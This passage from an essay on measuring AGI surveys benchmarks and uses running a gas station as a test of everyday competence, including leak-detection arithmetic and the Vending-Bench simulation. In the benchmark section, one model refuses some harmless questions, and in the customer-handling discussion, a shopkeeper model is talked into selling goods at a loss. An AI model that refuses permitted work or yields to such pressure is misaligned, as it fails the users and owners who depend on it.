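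Events have also weakened parts of Landgrebe and Smith's case. In their book, they called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, and argued that adequate training material for it could not be sampled. Developers trained models on text regardless, and the judges at UC San Diego mostly took one of them for the human. Landgrebe and Smith now allow that language models capture mostly correct syntax, which seems to understate the abilities of a program that can hold a conversation. In October 2026 they still predicted that machines would be unable to cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training material, but a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a very long sequence of that kind, arrived the next month.

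Landgrebe and Smith could consistently reply that mathematics has strict rules, so it belongs with what they call logic systems, while their argument was always about complex ones. If so, running a gas station would be a better test of their thesis than proving any theorem. They also document flaws in AI benchmarks at length, but concede that these flaws are no evidence that AGI is impossible. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable either. His remark suggests that a model running a gas station should be held to a human standard, and a human manager can run one without being able to predict when a rival will open across the road.

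## Test scores and whether ability carries over to new problems

School grades can help an employer choose a gas station manager, even though schools don't teach that job, because people who are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others. Nobody can assume this about a language model, which may do well on a test because its developers trained it on thousands of similar questions. Success on a set of tests is evidence of generality only if it makes success at a new, different task more likely. Researchers have tried to build such sets by covering many abilities, inventing problems that nobody could have prepared for, and asking easy questions in several slightly different versions.

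### An AGI score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and a large group of co-authors, including Gary Marcus, took the first approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Most modern IQ tests are based on the same theory. The test covers ten broad abilities, worth ten points each. A score of 100 would mean that a model matches a highly proficient, well-educated adult in all of them.

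| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a two-week trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
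| Long-term memory storage | Use a format agreed earlier in the week | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Read, calculate and react quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, and nothing in storing new memories. It also got no credit for "adaptation", a small part of the reasoning section in which the test-taker sorts cards and has to work out the unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

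These scores are old for this field, but there don't seem to be newer ones. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On a different broad index, kept by the research institute Epoch AI, scores rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That is clear progress, but index points don't translate into an AGI score, and we can't tell from them whether the memory score is still zero.

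How much the zero matters depends on how you combine the scores. Suppose a model gets 80% in nine abilities and nothing in the tenth. The ordinary average is

$$\frac{9 \times 80 + 0}{10} = 72$$

which sounds like a system most of the way to human level. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so it is

$$(80^9 \times 0)^{1/10} = 0$$

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average wrongly lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. Fourati uses a family of averages that contains both of the above,

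$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and below that it punishes weaknesses even harder. GPT-5 drops from 58 at $p = 1$ (a point above the published total) to 16 at $p = 0$ and to roughly zero at $p = -1$. Fourati's summary figure, averaged over that whole range, is 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

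GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on a constant that has nothing to do with GPT-5. The model scored zero on one ability, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. With ten abilities and one zero, making that number a thousand times smaller cuts the geometric mean in half.

No formula can settle which average is right, because that depends on whether something else can substitute for the missing ability. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a model with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommends publishing the score for each ability beside the total. It also describes long context windows and search tools as "capability contortions", workarounds that make a model look more general than it is. That seems a little harsh for a gas station, where it is normal for human managers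 to rely on a logbook. But the paper predicts that long context windows will fail as a substitute for memory in tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. If so, a model managing a station should get worse over the weeks.

### Whether models have a general factor

In psychology, "general intelligence" refers to what different mental abilities have in common. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a common factor, $g$, explains this. Researchers measure $g$ by finding the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60% in human test batteries. It also predicts job performance, so an employer hiring for a gas station can learn something about applicants from a test unrelated to selling fuel.

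*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same calculation to models instead of people and benchmarks instead of mental tests. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive. On five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models.

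This general factor is stronger than the one found in people, but part of its strength comes from models improving over time. Later models are better at almost everything, so scores on different tests rise together, as they would with age if you gave the same tests to a group ranging from toddlers to graduates. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77% of the variation in scores, so models that score above the trend on one test tend to do so on others.

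The "fall" in the title refers to a drop in how much of the variation among models the first factor explains. On a battery of four benchmarks, it explained 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models trained for long chains of reasoning arrived. The second figure comes from four models, which Krakauer admits is too few to confirm a second factor, and the fall may only reflect which four models were tested.

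Krakauer also removed the general factor and found that the leftover correlations between tests were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath general ability, but most of the negative average follows from the arithmetic of removing the factor. The five tests have almost equal weight in it, so each model's leftover scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above the line on one test has to be below it on another. If the leftover scores were equally spread on all five tests, this alone would give an average correlation of −0.25. It is more informative that leftover scores in competition mathematics went with those in graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests that models differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall level.

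A common factor in the scores doesn't prove that one mechanism inside the models produces them, because shared training text could have the same effect. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found a general factor across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it "artificial general achievement", since the benchmarks mostly reward what a model has already learned. We know that $g$ predicts job performance in people because psychologists have compared test scores with job performance for decades. More important for the gas station, the benchmarks in Krakauer's study include no jobs of that kind, so an owner can't yet use a model's high general factor to predict how it would manage the station.

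### ARC-AGI and problems built to be new

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 because he thought ordinary benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old answers is little help.

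AI systems did poorly on the puzzles for a long time. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score on a hidden set rose from 33% to 55.5% in a 2024 contest, still well short of the 85% target. A second version with harder rules in the same format followed in 2025. OpenAI's o3 model scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025), and the designers treat anything under 5% as noise. So hardly any of what o3 had learned about the first set carried over to the second, although a person who can do one set can usually make some progress on the other.

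*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, however, that four teams passed 85% on the second version of the test in December 2026. The winner scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier. These systems ran offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an openly available model. Several agents separately write small programs that might transform the grids correctly, test them, and pass them to another agent, which inspects and revises the answers. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Some of the credit for such a score therefore belongs to people who designed the system knowing what kind of test was coming, and a gas station owner could not count on their help.

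The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal, and reach it. This resembles a first day at work more than a written exam does. The score rewards efficiency by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reported at the launch that the leading models scored under 1% and humans 100%.

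The human figure is easy to misread. It means that people were able to solve every game, and an average person would score much lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at about 48% on the public games. The models' scores rose quickly:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
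|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups use the same model but differ in what their scaffolds let it remember. OpenAI's engineers looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result and found that the standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

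GPT-6 Astra shows the effect even more clearly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard one. But the headline goes too far, because the adapted harness contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep its own thoughts. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we would attribute that to their memory.

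The standard setup is still useful. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that it makes the model responsible for deciding which notes to keep, and that a future AGI ought to be able to manage under those conditions. Gas station workers need the same skill when the day shift hands over to the night shift. The adapted score measures how well Astra learns an unfamiliar game with its memory intact, while the standard score measures how well it learns when it has to leave itself good notes. Over months of running a business, even a good scaffold has to drop or summarise most of what happened, so the standard score, though lower, may be the better guide.

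Astra's efficiency surprised the test's designers, who had expected even successful models to need far more trial and error than people. They had recruited about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept track of the games in its own algebra-like shorthand for where things were and which moves came next. The scored games were not public and Astra had to discover their rules by playing, so its results are hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat patterns from their training. Astra also showed the sort of learning from feedback for which GPT-5 got no credit in the card-sorting task a year before.

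Keeping the games secret stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on other games of the same kind, and ARC Prize publishes 25 for anyone to play. So the result shows that models can learn new games of this general type, but not how far that ability extends to other kinds of problems. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, partly because the games are closed worlds with a definite goal, where the same action always has the same effect. At a gas station, a price cut that filled the forecourt last week may do nothing this week. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result impressive but said he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Researchers can test that prediction by giving models such tasks.

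### The car wash question

In early 2026 a much simpler test spread widely. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) describes a user who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. The versions of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini that Jo refers to all recommended walking.

Jo then tried to find out what would fix the error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question wrong 20 times out of 20. Adding the car's model, location and parking status to the prompt raised the success rate only to 30%. Instructing the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85%, apparently because the model then had to state what the trip was for. So the model had the knowledge it needed but usually failed to use it. The fix might not work for a model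 running a gas station, which would have a very long prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly 100 times out of 100 with those instructions alone, but in only 0 to 30% of trials when they were inside longer prompts of the kind that companies use in products.

One trick question proves little, and models may simply learn the answer once it is famous. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) is more informative because it changes one detail at a time. It measured how strongly seven models preferred walking or driving as the distance grew, first for the car wash and then for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should affect the choice for the coffee shop but not for the car wash, so a model that understood the car wash problem would prefer driving at every distance.

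All seven models' preference between walking and driving changed with distance along the same S-shaped curve, whether or not the question mentioned the car wash. Mentioning it only shifted the curve somewhat towards driving, and six of the models still favoured walking at 100 metres. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 questions right, so anyone who looked only at its answers would have concluded that it understood. But its curve had the same shape, which means it was still weighing distance against the need for the car. The car has to be at the car wash however short the trip is. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) describes the error as salience bias, in which a number in the question outweighs an unstated requirement. Businesses have many unstated requirements. A gas station manager might accept the cheapest delivery slot without considering that the station is closed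 at that hour.

### Easy questions asked many times

The car wash studies used models that are now old, so they don't show how common such lapses still are. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and those in a family require the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in details such as names, order or layout.

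The best five models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, then asked how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row. They ran every question six times and calculated

$$\text{family score} = \prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

where $c_j$ is the number of correct answers to version $j$ out of six, and each fraction is the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all correct. This is a severe standard. If a model gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right, its single-try score is 96% and its family score is 33%. On this measure the best five models averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% on a single try to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

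GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. It answered correctly 97.8% of the time, and if its errors had been spread randomly across questions, its chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been $0.978^{16}$, or about 70%. Its score was much higher than that because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Staff can learn to check for such errors. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from consistent failures and half from answers that changed between runs.

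"Easy for people" also needs qualifying. Individual human testers, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, but Kelly and colleagues had already removed every question that fewer than three of four people could solve. They also kept only questions that at least one model had failed, which put the models at a disadvantage. Nobody asked people to give 16 correct answers in a row. If a person's errors were random, a 90.8% success rate would produce a perfect run about one time in five. The 86% is therefore a good measure of how far models are from perfect consistency, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

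People and models differed more clearly in which questions they found hard. People did worst on mathematics and logic and best on looking at pictures, while the models did the reverse. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, and many were off by only one. Thinking for longer barely helped with pictures. Switching from low to high reasoning effort raised the family score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on pictures. That fits the idea that the models reason well but see poorly, since more reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never took in. The models also still made the car wash mistake at times. In 8% of wrong answers, they solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail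 that had changed.

### Theorems beside miscounted mugs

Models made these mistakes in the same year that they solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when you cut any single link, you can choose a set of loops that together pass along every link exactly twice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Kelly and colleagues also mention AI-assisted progress, with computer-checked proofs, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

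GPT-5.6 Sol is the most striking case. It settled the conjecture but did poorly on ARC Prize's games, a combination that would be astonishing in a person. It scored 7.8% on the games, and the scaffold accounted for much of this. But with its memory restored, it still got only 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

Part of the explanation is that a model can make many attempts at a proof and needs only one to succeed, because a checker can pick out the good one. A model with a 1% chance per attempt is over 99% likely to find a proof within 500 attempts. A manager gets one attempt at each decision. If the same model were right 99% of the time and made ten decisions a day, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through a month without a mistake. Most of those mistakes would be minor, and human managers make them too, so the station wouldn't necessarily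 fail. But a brilliant proof shows only how good a model's best work is, and its worst work also affects how well it runs a business.

The models' abilities are uneven, but they aren't narrow in the way that Deep Blue's were. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam and scored 100% on games with unknown rules, and no chess program could have attempted either test. On problems that arrive as text and fit within the model's memory, the evidence from 2026 supports a general ability to reason about unfamiliar things, at or above the level of most people. The evidence doesn't show that a model that succeeds at something hard can do everything easier, though we readily assume this of people. Each weak spot needs its own test, and these tests found weak spots in vision and in memory over long periods. A gas station owner who put such a model in charge would be wise to send it the tank levels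 as numbers rather than photographs of the gauge.

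## What running a gas station requires

Nobody appears to have put a language model in charge of a gas station, or at least nobody had published such a trial by early December 2026. The example has no clear origin. People use it as shorthand for ordinary work, much as the blog post *AGI is Here* (2026) uses making a peanut butter sandwich. *AGI is Here* grants that the models of the time couldn't make one, but attributes this to the harness (or scaffold) rather than the model. A commenter suggested a different weakness, "navigating abstract domains with bad feedback loops", which means work where you find out late, or never, whether you chose well. Running a gas station involves many physical tasks and many decisions of this kind, so anyone who wants to use it as a test has to break the job into its separate tasks first.

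### The job, task by task

Take a station that sells 100,000 gallons a month from one underground tank, and has a small shop and a few employees.

| Task | Is reasoning in text enough? | What else the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | Nearly | Rivals' prices, and memory of how drivers reacted to earlier changes |
| Fuel deliveries | Yes, if a gauge supplies the tank level | A record of orders already placed |
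| Shop stock | Partly | Memory, and someone to count what is on the shelves |
| Staff rotas | Mostly | Memory of rules and promises |
| Accounts | Yes, if the records are complete | A person with legal authority to sign for the business |
| Complaints | Often | Authority to give refunds; sometimes sight |
| Theft | No | Sight |
| Age checks | No | Sight, and a seller who answers to the law |
| Fraud | Partly | Sight and hands, to check pumps for devices that copy cards |
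| Shelves and cleaning | No | Sight and hands |
| Faulty pumps | Often, for the diagnosis | Hands, and a qualified technician |
| Spill or fire | No | Sight, hands and a trained operator on site |
| Robbery | Hardly | Sight, and someone to look after the staff |

A model should do best at the decisions, since most of them reach the manager as numbers or messages. Suppose the station sells 100,000 gallons and makes 30 cents on each. If it cuts the price by 5 cents, it has to sell 20% more fuel, or 120,000 gallons, to earn the same amount. Any current model can work that out. It is harder to predict whether enough drivers will come and whether the station across the road will match the cut by lunchtime. The manager's best evidence is what happened after the last few price cuts, so a model without those records is at a disadvantage however well it reasons.

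Ordering fuel is closer to pure calculation. A 12,000-gallon tank has room for a 7,500-gallon delivery only when it is down to 4,500 gallons. At sales of about 3,226 gallons a day, the truck then has some 33 hours to arrive before the pumps run dry. A short program can handle this in a normal week, but a manager is most useful when the road floods or a holiday weekend doubles sales.

Planning a staff rota is harder than it looks. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* gives the similar example of planning a child's summer, which involves hundreds of constraints and a conversation with several people over many days. The planner has to decide what to ask, when to follow up and what is safe to assume. The essay predicted that the models of early 2025 would struggle with this. Staff also expect the rules to stay the same from week to week, but an AI shop manager in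 San Francisco forgot a staff policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Ordering stock requires the same kind of memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes a model that misordered supplies once its old orders had left the context window.

Some of the work of dealing with people can be done through text. If a driver phones to complain that the fuel stalled their car, the manager should ask which pump they used and when, look for similar complaints, and find out whether anyone has checked the tank for water. A model could do all of that. It could also be too accommodating, as when Anthropic employees talked a shopkeeper model into selling goods at a loss. Age checks are harder to do from text. US law bars shops from selling tobacco to anyone under 21, and somebody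 has to compare the customer's face with the photograph on their ID. Visual perception is also where the models did worst on easy questions.

How much of the physical work a model can get done depends largely on whether it has people to direct. Robots have begun to do some of it, though TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that two of the six fell short. Diagnosing a fault, however, doesn't take hands. If one hose is slow and the others are fine, a clogged filter is a good guess. If every pump is slow on regular but not on diesel, the trouble is more likely to be at the regular tank. A model can work this out from a cashier's description and call the right technician to make the repair.

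### Emergencies and legal authority

Emergencies require abilities that a text-based system lacks. *Understanding the training ABCs of Underground Storage Tanks*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, explains that attendants are usually "Class C operators", the people who respond first to a spill or an alarm. Elsewhere, J. J. Keller says they should recognise every light on the alarm panel and have the fire department's number and the station's address ready. They should also know that the emergency stop switch cuts power to all the pumps, and not confuse it with the "All Stop" button on the till.

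A model with access to the alarm panel could make the calls, and cut the power if someone had wired the switch so that the model could control it. It couldn't move a frightened customer away from a burning car. In a robbery, a cashier is usually wise to hand over the money. A manager's judgement matters more beforehand, for example in deciding how little cash to keep in the till.

Emergencies are also so rare that an ordinary trial would probably miss them. If a station has one every five years, a month-long trial has about a 1 in 60 chance of including one, so an experimenter would have to stage drills.

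Federal rules also restrict who can hold the job. *Subpart J—Operator Training*, in the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), requires owners to designate at least one Class A and one Class B operator for the tanks at each site. According to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), Class A operators have primary responsibility for the tanks and for compliance, and Class B operators have daily responsibility on site. The Class B operator is often the station manager, who has 30 days to complete the training.

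Much of that training is text. EPA's *Class A and Class B UST Operator Training and Exams* offers an online course with a built-in test, which a model that does well on graduate-level science would very likely pass. But eCFR's *§ 280.242 Requirements for operator training* refers to an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, so a station run by a model would still need people to hold these posts, at least on paper. This has no bearing on the model's intelligence, just as being barred from running a pharmacy without a pharmacist's licence has no bearing on a brilliant chemist's.

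### The case of the missing fuel

Checking an underground fuel tank for leaks involves both routine calculation and a puzzle. Nobody can see a leak in a buried tank, but owners can look for one by comparing the amount of fuel that should be in the tank with the amount that is there. EPA's *Doing Inventory Control Right For Underground Storage Tanks* (1993) explains this method.

Each day someone measures the depth of the fuel to the nearest eighth of an inch, with a stick or a gauge, and converts it to gallons using a chart for that tank. They then calculate the "book" inventory, which is what the tank ought to contain:

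$$B = S + D - P$$

Here $S$ is the measured amount at the start of the day, $D$ is the fuel delivered and $P$ is the fuel pumped. Say the tank starts with 3,800 gallons, a truck delivers 7,500, and customers pump 3,226. The book inventory is 8,074 gallons. If the evening measurement comes to 8,036, the tank is 38 gallons short.

One short day means very little, since the two figures hardly ever match exactly. At the end of the month the manager adds up the daily differences, counting overages as positive and shortages as negative, and compares the size of the total with a limit:

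$$L = 0.01\,T + 130$$

where $T$ is the number of gallons that passed through the tank. eCFR's *§ 280.43 Methods of release detection for tanks* sets the same figure, 1% of throughput plus 130 gallons. For 100,000 gallons this gives 1,000 + 130 = 1,130 gallons. A shortage of 38 gallons on every day of a 31-day month adds up to 1,178, so the manager should suspect a leak. At exactly 1,130 gallons, the form in the 1993 booklet would let the tank pass, because it asks only whether the difference is larger than the limit. EPA's *Release Detection for Underground Storage Tanks (USTs)*, which is more recent, treats a difference equal to the limit as a possible leak too.

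The limit applies to each tank, or each group of tanks that share fuel, not to the whole station. Another station might also sell 100,000 gallons a month, but from several tanks, and be missing 300 gallons. That loss would be within the limit if the formula were applied to the whole station. But if all 300 gallons came from a diesel tank that sold only 15,000, that tank would be over its own limit of 280.

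A spreadsheet could do all the work described so far except measure the fuel with the stick. But according to the 1993 booklet, inspections across the US had shown that most people who thought they were doing inventory control weren't doing it in a way likely to find leaks. Human performance can therefore be a low standard for a model to meet.

Finding out where the 1,178 gallons went takes more thought. A misread stick is an obvious suspect, but we can nearly rule it out without leaving the office. Each evening's reading is also the next morning's starting figure, so a wrong reading makes one day look short and the next day look over by the same amount. If $E_0$ is the first reading of the month, $E_n$ is the last, and $d_i$ is the difference on day $i$, then

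$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = E_n - E_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} P_i$$

Apart from any readings before and after deliveries, only the first and last measurements count. In the example tank in EPA's booklet, an inch of fuel near the 43-inch mark is 105 gallons, so a misreading of the stick would have to be off by about 11 inches to explain the loss.

The pumps may be giving out more fuel than they record. The regulation allows their meters an error of 6 cubic inches in every 5 gallons, or about 0.52%. Over 100,000 gallons, that is roughly 520 gallons, less than half of what is missing. Meter error could explain the whole loss only if the meters were well outside the permitted range.

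Short deliveries are a more likely cause. The station gets about 13 deliveries a month, so a supplier who delivered 90 gallons less than the receipt each time would account for nearly all of the loss. This would show up as missing fuel only if the manager had used the receipts for $D$. EPA's method calls for the receipt figure when customers keep pumping during a delivery, as they probably would at a busy station. The manager can check for short deliveries by closing the pumps during the next one and measuring the tank before and after it.

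A leak of this size would drain about 1.6 gallons an hour, so the tank should lose about 13 gallons if the station closes for eight hours overnight, when nobody is delivering or selling fuel. That would lower the fuel level in EPA's example tank by an eighth of an inch, the smallest difference the stick can show. An electronic gauge would show smaller changes, though the manager would still have to allow for fuel shrinking as it cools. Theft at night might look just like a leak.

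A model can do this reasoning, since it is all text and numbers, but it needs someone else to close the pumps, or a gauge that sends its readings. It also needs to know what the law requires next, which depends on the pattern of the loss. Under eCFR's *§ 280.50 Reporting of suspected releases*, owners normally have 24 hours to report a suspected leak, but they don't have to report one bad month of inventory figures if a second month fails to confirm it. A sudden loss is a separate reason to report. So losing 38 gallons a day for 31 days carries different legal duties from losing the same 1,178 gallons in one night. Once a suspected leak is reportable, the owner has 7 days to investigate and confirm it, under a regulation that J. J. Keller (2022) reproduces. The first step is a physical test of the system, and the testing company typically takes the tank out of service for several hours to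 do it.

The stick method has nearly disappeared as an official leak check. EPA accepts it only for tanks that were in the ground by 11 April 2016, only together with periodic tightness tests, and only for ten years after installation or upgrade, so it should have expired for practically every tank by April 2026. Oregon stopped accepting it as the primary check in December 2008, under Oregon Administrative Rule 340-150-0430. Automatic gauges still have to make the same comparison, and they must also be able to detect a leak of 0.2 gallons an hour, or about 150 gallons a month, much less than the 1,130 the stick method allows.

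These gauges record deliveries, raise alarms and send readings to computers elsewhere, so they now do almost all the arithmetic. But somebody still has to decide what each alarm means. For gauges that test continuously, EPA accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5%, so a station with three tanks and one result a month for each could get nearly two false alarms a year.

### Twelve hundred decisions a month

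Suppose that the manager makes 40 decisions a day, or 1,200 in a 30-day month, and gets 99.9% of them right. These numbers are only illustrative. By LeCun's formula, the chance of a month without any error is

$$0.999^{1200} \approx 0.30$$

so about two months in three would contain at least one. That sounds bad, but the formula counts a mistake that the manager corrects ten minutes later. If someone catches a share $c$ of the errors in time, it becomes

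$$P(\text{no lasting error}) = \bigl(1 - e(1 - c)\bigr)^n$$

With an error rate of $e = 0.001$ and $c = 0.95$, the chance of a month without a lasting error is $0.99995^{1200}$, or about 94%. Checking can matter more than getting things right the first time. A manager who is right only 99% of the time but catches 95% of the errors has about a 55% chance of such a month, compared with 30% for a manager who is right 99.9% of the time but never checks. Over a year, the 94% chance falls to about 49%.

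This assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, and that each has the same chance of being caught. Neither is likely to be true. A model that has the wrong tank capacity in its notes will get every fuel order wrong until someone corrects the note. If errors came in batches of twelve but were just as common overall, the chance of a month without errors would rise from 30% to about 90%. A bad month would contain at least a dozen mistakes, though, so the owner might well prefer scattered errors. Some errors are also harder to catch than others, because a model that checks its orders against the same wrong note will approve them.

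The 95% also hides large differences between tasks. Software can keep a misplaced decimal point off the sign by refusing any fuel price below cost, and a duplicate order shows up in the records. But if the price is three cents too high all year, no alarm goes off, and customers buy their fuel elsewhere without complaining. The commenter on *AGI is Here* had this kind of work in mind, and assuming a high catch rate for it would be optimistic.

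### Stations with nobody on site

Many stations already sell fuel with no staff present. The driver puts in a card, the bank approves a maximum amount, the pump measures the fuel and the card reader charges for it. A gauge tracks the tank level, and a person in an office, or a simple program, orders more fuel. Workers visit to clean and make repairs. Such stations are common in parts of Europe, and none of their machines has anything like general intelligence.

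Gas station shops can also operate without a checkout. Amazon sells them a system called Just Walk Out, which uses cameras and sensors to identify what each shopper takes and charge for it. Amazon advertises that shops can stay open around the clock "without staff", citing a small Simply Fresh store at an electric car charging station at London Gatwick. Somebody still has to fill the shelves, so "without staff" presumably means without a cashier.

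These systems work largely because engineers removed tasks from the job. Drivers who pay first can't leave without paying. A station that takes no cash has no till to rob, and one that sells no tobacco or alcohol has to check far fewer customers' ages. A language model in charge of such a station might keep it profitable for a year while doing very little, because the card readers and gauges would handle most of the tasks. The owner would learn more about the model from how it handled exceptions, such as a gauge reading that shows 1,178 gallons missing.

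## Simulated businesses and paid computer work

A month at a real gas station would probably pass without an emergency, but a programmer can put a year's worth of problems into a simulation. The best-known simulation of this kind is of a vending machine. It has no pumps, staff or night shift, but its manager still has to order stock before it runs out, set prices and remember what a supplier promised last week. Software does all the physical work, so the model's lack of a body can't explain a bad result.

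### How Vending-Bench works

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that studies what happens when models run businesses. In their test, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a vending machine. Each step is easy, and only the length of the job makes it hard. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine where it is. It can send and read email, search the web, save notes, and check its bank balance and storeroom.

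The agent handles physical tasks by writing instructions to a second agent, which stands in for a human worker. The second agent can restock the machine, collect the cash, change the prices and count the remaining stock. Each action moves the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it learns what has sold.

The agent searches the web for real wholesalers and emails the ones it finds, but OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies, using online information about each wholesaler's products. If the agent then orders 60 cans of Red Bull and gives a delivery address and an account number, the cans arrive in the storeroom a few days later.

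The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, a normal number of daily sales, and an elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. Roughly,

$$\text{daily sales} \approx b\left(1 + \varepsilon\,\frac{p - p_0}{p_0}\right)m$$

where $b$ is normal sales, $p$ is the agent's price, $p_0$ is the reference price, $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity, and $m$ adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. The simulation then adds some random noise. Suppose a soda normally sells 10 cans a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −1.5. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales by 30%, to 7 cans. If each can costs the agent $1.00, its daily profit falls from $10.00 to $9.80. The agent can't see the formula, but it can try both prices and keep a record, provided it allows for weekends and rain.

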